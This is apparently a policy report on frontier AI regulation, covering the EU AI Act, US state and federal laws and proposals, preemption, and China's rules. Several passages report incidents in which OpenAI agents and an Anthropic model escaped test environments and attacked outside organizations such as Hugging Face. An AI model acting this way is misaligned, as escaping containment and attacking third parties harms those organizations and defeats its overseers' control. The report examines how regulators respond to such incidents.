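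A narrow law would give officials fewer chances to interfere. Auditors enforcing a single limit on research computing power would need to know what a company's chips are doing, but nobody would have to approve its models' answers. Officials could still harass a company through its audits, but if the same numerical limit applied to every company, they could not quietly set a stricter one for it. Such a limit comes closer to answering the objection than the other available replies. Amodei's proposed power to block models that pose an "unacceptable" risk leaves much more to officials' judgment.

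### Whether existing law is enough

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Free to Prosper* urges Congress to address AI's risks only where existing laws have demonstrably fallen short. Sacks thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies. Conn Carroll (2026), in *The Hammurabi solution to AI*, would rely on strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. Legislators would not need to know which precautions work, since companies would have a financial reason to find out. The European Union applies strict liability to standalone software from December 9, 2026, although it also has the AI Act.

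This argument is fairly strong for ordinary harms, but it depends on courts applying existing laws to AI. According to Just Security, the industry tells legislators that general laws already cover AI, then tells judges in lawsuits over suicide and violence that those laws were not meant for it. The White House would further weaken this check on developers by stopping states from penalizing them when someone else uses their models to break the law. Legislators could close these gaps by stating that liability applies to AI.

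Government approval might also weaken liability. Londoño asks in a Cato Institute statement (*Cato's Londoño*, 2026) whether a company could still be liable if it made a false safety claim and the government cleared its model anyway. Amodei's outline avoids this problem by preserving liability.

Existing law is much less useful for controlling the pace of development. An aviation regulator can regulate AI in an aircraft, but not a developer's use of one model to build the next. Liability is also a weak deterrent against the largest catastrophes.

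Sacks says worried companies should slow down voluntarily. He told them that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", and in the same post accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But without a waiver, the agreement he recommends would carry the antitrust risk the companies want to avoid.

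## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has passed a law on frontier AI safety, while the US Congress has not. The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its rules are taking effect in stages. They apply to any company that offers AI in the EU, wherever it is based, so American developers have to comply if they want European customers. Most of the rules concern AI products, and a smaller set concerns the most capable models. The European Commission holds that the rules for these models already apply while a model is still in testing, but legal experts doubt this.

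### Rules for products and uses

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is the trained component, and a system is the product around it, such as a chatbot. A company's duties for a system depend mainly on what people use it for.

The Act bans a few uses outright, such as manipulating people or scoring them unfairly in ways that threaten their rights. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover. A second tier covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or AI safety components in medical devices. Companies that make high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.

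The third tier covers transparency duties, most of which took effect on August 2, 2026. Chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes must be labeled (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

### Rules for general-purpose models

A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that can generate text, images or video usually counts as one if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must document it, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

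Providers have further duties if a model has "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission's examples include biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. A provider can argue that its model does not present such risks, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the provision that contains the main duties for these models. The provider must:

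- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattacks.

The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It does not need the Commission's permission to train the model. The Act sets no limit on how capable a model may be or how quickly a company may build the next one.

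### One model from training to release

A hypothetical company plans to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It has 20,000 chips, and each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so together they perform 10¹⁹. The run reaches 10²³ FLOP in less than three hours, passes 10²⁵ after about 12 days and ends after about 58 days.

The Commission's guidelines apply the duties from the start of the main training run, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. On that reading, the company's calendar might look like this:

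| Date | What the company does | What the Act requires, as the Commission reads it |
|---|---|---|
| February 1 | Settles its plan, so it knows the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission by February 15 |
| March 1 | Starts the main training run | Begin documentation and all four systemic-risk duties, though there is little to evaluate yet |
| March 12 | Passes 10²⁵ FLOP | Nothing new, because the company has already notified the Commission |
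| Late April | Finishes the run, tests the model and begins to use it internally | Evaluate the model and report any serious incident during testing |
| July 1 | Releases the model in Europe | Publish the training summary and inform businesses that build on the model |
| After July 1 | Updates the model | Continue all of these duties until it retires the model |

If the duties begin only at release, as some lawyers argue, the company has almost nothing to do under the Act before July 1.

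An update by the original provider does not create a new model, however much computing power it uses. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that a different company becomes the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the original computation. That company's duties would cover only its changes. For a model trained with about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold would be about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

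The Act can also apply to a model that its developer never sells. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the rules may not cover a provider that uses its own model only for inessential internal work, but they do if the model has systemic risk. There is probably still a gap, because the Act defines putting a system into service partly as a company's own use of it "in the Union". A developer that used its newest model only in California, to do AI research, could argue that the Act did not apply.

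### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or which risks are too high. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on July 10, 2025, gives more detail. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk. A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties but must convince the Commission by other means that it meets them.

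The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

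The Act presumes that a company complies if it follows an official European technical standard, but not if it follows the Code. The Commission can therefore still find that a company that signed the Code has broken the law.

The safety and security chapter also commits signatories to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, which could slow development. Each company writes its own criteria, as with the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024, but European officials can now demand to see the assessment and act if it is inadequate.

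### Enforcement powers

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until a year later. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The AI Office can now:

- require a company to hand over documents and information
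- evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and demand access to do so
- require the company to reduce a risk
- restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have the company withdraw or recall it
- fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The 15 million euros is the higher figure only for companies with turnover below 500 million euros. For larger companies, the percentage applies to turnover in the preceding financial year, which greatly lowers the maximum fine for the leading developers because their revenue is growing so fast. A company that took in $5 billion last year and $60 billion this year would face a maximum fine of $150 million, not $1.8 billion.

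Losing the European market could cost the company far more than a fine. If it earned a fifth of its current revenue in the EU, a ban on selling its models there would cost it $12 billion a year in sales. Developers therefore have more reason to fear a restriction than a fine, provided they think the Commission would restrict their models.

The Commission may not have enough staff to use these powers fully. Before they took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the office has the legal powers it needs but not enough political backing, money or expertise. A scientific panel of 60 outside experts helps the office, which has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers inside AI companies.

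### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first major test of these powers involves two similar incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that such requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

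Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It also wanted to know whether the attacks had affected any EU-based organizations.

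OpenAI may also have broken a reporting duty. In May, its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the incident report that the Act required.

### Does the research exemption cover the tests?

Both companies could argue that the Act does not apply to what happened. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, gives the full wording. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* describes a second obstacle for the Commission. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use for research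 before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is essentially product legislation. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

The Commission replies that a provider must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. The notification rule supports this reading. A provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will pass the threshold, which would make little sense if the Act applied to models only after their release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

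The answer may depend on which models the companies were testing. The guidelines treat all of a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model, so the exemption might not cover tests of an updated version of a model already on the market. The companies would have a stronger case if the models were entirely new.

The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. This exception fits an escape poorly because OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside the test environment, even though they affected real organizations. The Commission's argument about a model's whole life seems stronger, but it rests on guidelines that are not legally binding, as the Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

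The companies may also have a defense based on timing. OpenAI disclosed its attack on July 21, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. Officials might avoid this problem by investigating how the companies have assessed and contained the risks since August 2.

If the companies' interpretation prevailed, the Act would mostly regulate release and would have the same weakness as other release rules.

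### The Digital Omnibus

While the Commission was preparing to enforce the rules on models, EU legislators postponed the rules on high-risk systems. They did so in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, 2026. That was six days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets these new dates:

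| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The legislators postponed the original dates mainly because the supporting institutions were not ready. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards for compliance, and member states were late in setting up national authorities. The legislators concluded that keeping the original dates would raise costs too much. They also softened companies' duty to make sure that their staff understand AI. Companies must now take measures to support that understanding, but the law does not require staff to reach a particular level of knowledge.

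Although the Omnibus weakened parts of the Act, it also added two bans on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The bans took effect on December 2, 2026. They apply to systems made for these purposes and to systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material because they lack adequate safeguards. According to the law's preamble, the bans should not prevent companies from developing the underlying technical capabilities.

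The AI Office also gained stronger powers over AI systems that run on a model from the same company, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. It can inspect a company's premises in the EU and charge a company that ignores its orders up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. The regulation's text limits these powers to AI systems, although *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, describes them as powers over model providers.

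The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models in place. The delay may bring some hiring software and medical products to Europe sooner, but it gives frontier developers no extra freedom to train models.

### Which parts could slow frontier development

The bans, the high-risk duties and the transparency rules govern products sold or used in Europe. A company can usually comply by changing its product or keeping it off the European market, and neither requires it to slow its research. The copyright policy and the summary of training data could affect what data a company uses, but they do not limit how much it trains.

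The systemic-risk duties are more likely to affect the pace of development. Evaluations and security work take staff time and computing power, though a company can do much of this while training continues. A longer delay is likely only if the company finds a serious problem and has to fix it before going on. The Code's promise to proceed only when risks are acceptable is the closest thing to a brake in the European rules, but it depends heavily on the company's own judgment.

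Investigators could also demand changes to how companies test their models. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators might restrict models' access to the internet until a company had fixed its safety problems. He considers market restrictions one of the Act's strongest tools but notes that a company can say it has shut down the offending model and moved on to another. A restriction in Europe would also leave the company free to use the model for research in the United States.

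European officials have begun to discuss the speed of AI development. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would bring the leading AI companies together to talk about pacing, and on October 9 the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control and recursive self-improvement, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. A Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. However, the Act contains no waiting period between models and no cap on computing power for research, so a European limit on the speed of development would need new legislation.

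## State laws in the United States and the dispute over a federal law

Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted laws on frontier AI safety, and only California's is in force so far. The laws mainly require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. An earlier California bill would also have prohibited companies from using or releasing a model that was too dangerous. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and no such prohibition has taken effect in any state since.

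### The bill that California's governor vetoed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, if the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by training a covered model further with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, if that cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the FLOP thresholds every year.

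Before starting to train a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The definition excluded copies that other people had downloaded and ran themselves. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would also have needed a way to shut down their customers' models.

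SB 1047 would have required the developer to assess, after training, whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model or used it except to train it, evaluate it or comply with the law. A company that used a dangerous model for research on its successor would probably have broken this rule, so the bill could have slowed development directly. However, the bill did not define "unreasonable", and the developer would have made the first assessment.

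If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for later violations. If that computing cost $1 billion, the maximum fines would be $100 million and $300 million. The attorney general could also ask a court to order a company to stop.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give people a false sense of security. He also thought the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model, and that California needed better evidence before it regulated. But he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe and accepted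 that it might have to act without Congress.

Although Newsom had objected to the threshold, a year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only above 10²⁶ FLOP and leaves smaller models for future legislation. SB 53 differed from the earlier bill mainly in what it required of companies above the threshold. By then, experts Newsom had asked to study frontier AI policy had also given him a report that partly met his demand for evidence.

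### What the three states enacted

The three laws share most of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later training by the developer. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

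A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. With each new model it releases, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours.

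The main differences appear in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the amended RAISE Act as introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting other critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
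| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with the framework and audit duties a year later |

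Under SB 53, each company writes its own framework and decides how much risk to accept. The state can fine a company for breaking its framework, so a voluntary promise becomes binding once the company includes it. But the company can also remove the promise later. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause in February 2026, and a company that did the same to its framework would only have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

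New York and Illinois prohibit large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement contains little more than the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. New York's law may become stricter without another vote, because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements.

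The Illinois audit checks whether a company has followed the law and its own framework. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The company must give the auditor the unredacted documents, though it can forbid copying or note-taking to protect its secrets. It then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit should expose a company that ignores its own procedures, but it is less likely to expose one that carefully follows weak procedures, because the auditor does not have to decide whether the models are safe.

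### What legislators gave up

No state revived SB 1047's shutdown requirement. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it one of the bill's most controversial parts and notes that it went well beyond anything considered in the negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after legislators had agreed to rewrite it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she thought the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".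 She signed the rewritten act on March 27, 2026. It closely follows California's law, drops the ban on unsafe releases, and reduces the maximum fines to a tenth of the original amounts.

Legislators in both states also dropped mandatory audits. The RAISE Act originally required them, and SB 53 did for part of 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had planned to start them in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators had removed the requirement by September 2025, and the committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal among the changes made to satisfy opponents, along with a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

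Illinois kept the audit requirement in its bill, and the Daily Herald reports that the bill still passed the House unanimously, drew only five no votes in the Senate, and had the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. So the two leading developers no longer regarded audits as a reason to oppose a state law. They may have found the Illinois audit easier to accept because it cannot delay a release.

Legislators also narrowed some types of reportable incident in SB 53 to those that actually caused harm, according to the committee's list. This change attracted less attention but may matter more. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 illustrates the effect. SB 1047 would have given a developer 72 hours to report a model that acted on its own, or a critical failure of its controls, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The July attack would probably have qualified. SB 53 defines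 incidents much as Anthropic's June proposal does, so OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report. It could make the same argument under the wording in New York and Illinois.

CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed while those close to existing industry practice became law. According to SB 53, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. The laws therefore require the most change from companies that had fallen behind, and they make it harder for the others to stop publishing their frameworks.

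Colorado's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI products instead of frontier models. It requires reasonable care to prevent discrimination by systems that help decide matters such as hiring, lending and housing. It was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026. Like the delay to the EU's high-risk rules, the postponement gave businesses more time to prepare but did not directly affect how fast developers could train new models.

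### Enforcement so far

California's first major case against a frontier developer relies on older state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

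Those laws allow court orders and the recovery of profits. Apart from its whistleblower rules, SB 53 lets the attorney general seek only a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This suggests that SB 53 will be more useful to prosecutors as a source of information than as a punishment, because its reports and published frameworks could provide evidence for cases under other laws.

In August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the bill before it passed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Its request came after the attack and before the lawsuit, so it may partly have been an attempt to limit the damage to its reputation.

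In 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must begin annual reports on the incidents it has reviewed, without identifying the companies. The state's Department of Technology must also advise legislators by January 1, 2027, on whether the definition of a frontier model still fits the technology. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

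### Attempts to displace state law

Congress could override all of these state laws through preemption. SB 53 has a clause making it yield to federal law, but federal law would prevail even without the clause, because the US Constitution makes valid federal laws supreme.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI, without putting federal safety rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove this moratorium. If the House's version had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53 until 2035.

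President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. The order criticized Colorado's act by name, though it had not yet taken effect. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal law.

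One argument against a state AI law is that it regulates commerce beyond the state's borders. The Supreme Court weakened this argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of the pigs came from other states. By analogy, a state could set conditions on how companies make the AI models they sell there. But a law that restricted research with no connection to the state would be harder to defend.

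The order has not stopped states from acting. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed its law the following summer. According to Capitol News Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker said when he signed it that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but were unwilling to.

### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI.

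Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks much like those in SB 53. They could be fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation, whereas California's maximum is $1 million for the whole violation. Trahan's office says the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general would help enforce the national standards. Roll Call points out that the bill does not distinguish this from preemption. Whichever term is used, state legislatures could not strengthen the rules on development while the preemption lasted.

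The draft federal law's distinction between developing and deploying AI matters a great deal for controlling the pace of development. The draft would probably override California's SB 27, the bill introduced in December to limit computing power for frontier research, because the bill would regulate development. A state rule on chatbots for children, which concerns deployment, could survive. The draft would replace state laws with national standards for transparency, audits and whistleblowers, which would not directly limit how fast companies improve their models.

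The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal, would give federal officials more power over model releases. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights on request. A company that refused could not deploy its model and would risk a fine of at least $1 million a day. A company that took part could still deploy a model that did badly in the tests, but officials would learn much more about the model than they would from a published framework.

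Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, has proposed a bill closer to SB 1047. It would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. This could allow a dangerous system to be stopped quickly, but it would not slow development unless someone had the authority and the will to use it.

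None of these bills goes as far as the ban on superintelligence proposed by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. In September, members of both parties expected no action on any of them. Democratic Senator Mark Warner explained that "we never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

### A power the federal government already has

The federal government can restrict AI models without a new law, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. CSIS describes the June 12 order as an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable. Congress created the modern export-control system in 2018 to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign rivals, and the Commerce Department runs it.

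Under these rules, if a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, that generally counts as an export to the person's home country. This helps explain how an export control could affect users inside the United States.

Officials can impose export controls quickly because Congress exempted these controls from many of the usual procedures. They generally do not have to publish a draft, invite comments or defend their decision in an ordinary court review of agency action. State officials enforcing SB 53 have much less power, but they must follow published thresholds and go to court to collect a fine.

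The June directive restricted access to finished models but did not set a general limit on training, so it is a poor substitute for a law on the pace of AI development. A company could keep developing a model with staff who were allowed to use it, and its rivals would face no restriction. Preempting state AI laws would not limit this federal power, so companies that want one predictable set of rules would also need Congress to limit it.

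### One national rule or a federal minimum

Supporters of a single national rule say that companies should not have to follow fifty different laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, warn of an emerging patchwork of state laws. But Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, considers the three frontier laws so similar that they already amount to a national standard in practice.

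The texts of the laws support the second view. A company can satisfy all three states by reporting incidents within 72 hours, commissioning the Illinois audit and filing two short disclosure statements. All three laws also let companies follow equivalent federal rules for incident reporting if the state has approved them. Illinois would also accept a federal law in place of its whole act, but only if that law requires independent audits. The complaint about a patchwork is stronger for AI law as a whole, since states have introduced hundreds of bills on many subjects.

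The case for a federal law would also be stronger if states began to limit the speed of development. A company cannot train the same model at different speeds for California and Texas, so the strictest large state could set the pace for the entire country, and people elsewhere would have no vote on it. The federal government is also better placed to use classified information about foreign developers and to negotiate with China. These are good reasons to prefer a national speed limit, if Congress is willing to pass one.

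The alternative is a federal minimum that every state must meet and any state may exceed, like the federal minimum wage. In a statement quoted by Roll Call, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said the Obernolte-Trahan draft would instead turn today's minimum into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts. Their case is stronger because states have so far passed three frontier safety laws and Congress has passed none.

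A three-year limit on preemption makes a mistake easier to correct, but three years is a long time in AI. If models kept improving at twice their earlier rate, as METR estimated for Anthropic, they would make about six years of progress at the old pace in that time. For disclosure and incident reporting, a federal minimum seems better, because complying with several similar laws costs these companies little. For limits on the speed of AI development, the case for a national rule is stronger than the case for state rules, but Congress could leave state limits in place until it had enacted its own.

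### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Their committees can then hold hearings and demand documents from AI companies without the president's consent. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda.

Passing a law will be harder. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both houses, including many Republicans. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need his signature. It also found little sign that the issue of AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so Republicans may feel little pressure to break with him.

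The result also makes broad preemption less likely, because Democrats can refuse to pass it unless they get safety rules in return. That gives both parties a reason to bargain, because the White House wants to displace state laws and many Democrats want national duties for developers. Meanwhile, the states are still acting first. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress begins its term.

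## National laws in China, South Korea, Japan and other countries

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, almost a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force. South Korea, Japan, Vietnam and Kazakhstan have since passed AI laws. Some of these laws can keep a product off the market, while Japan's carries no penalties. None of them limits how fast a company may train more capable models.

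### China's checks before public release

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. The Measures cover services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China. A provider must use lawfully obtained training data, respect copyright and privacy, and prevent its service from producing banned content. Banned content includes calls to overthrow the socialist system, so the Measures serve political control as well as safety.

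Article 17 has the most effect on when a service can launch. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Officials interpret this broadly enough to include most public chatbots. They can refuse to accept a filing, and the provider can't launch the service to the public until they accept it.

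China's cybersecurity standards committee described the assessment in a technical document published in February 2024. The company checks at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. It then gives the model at least 1,000 test questions, and the model must answer at least 90 percent of them acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a set that it ought to answer, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive.

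Development can continue while a release waits, as it did with Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot. Baidu unveiled it to invited users on March 16, 2023, and opened it to the public on August 31, after officials had cleared it. In June, the company announced a stronger version of the underlying model. Regulation may not explain the whole five-and-a-half-month delay, since the agencies were still writing the Measures for most of that time. The system has not kept many products out, either. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the filing.

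Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese developer could therefore train a frontier model and use it for its own research without filing anything under the Measures. The rules on training data can force a company to clean its data and train again, but only if it wants to offer the model to the public. An earlier, harsher draft would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, and given them three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content. The final version calls for "effective measures" to improve the data and drops the three-month deadline.

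Since September 1, 2025, separate rules have required providers to label AI-generated content. Users must be able to see or hear some of the labels, while others are in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for the metadata labels and warn users about content that appears to be AI-generated. Adding the labels to a product may take a company's engineers some time, but the rules do not affect training.

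Chinese policy relies heavily on binding law. In *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, Du (2025) coded policy documents from 2017 to 2024 and found that binding legislation made up 37.9 percent of the regulatory approaches in the Chinese documents. This figure measures emphasis and doesn't show that the law restrains the most dangerous work. China's main AI rules take effect when a product reaches the public.

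### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license. The Ministry of Commerce (2026) invited comments until November 15, but with immediate effect, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let a foreign owner take control of it. This requirement also covers exports that had begun but were not complete.

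In a report for the state news agency Xinhua on the ministry's explanation, Xie and Huang (2026) write that the draft would, for example, ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code and require an export license for technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defense.

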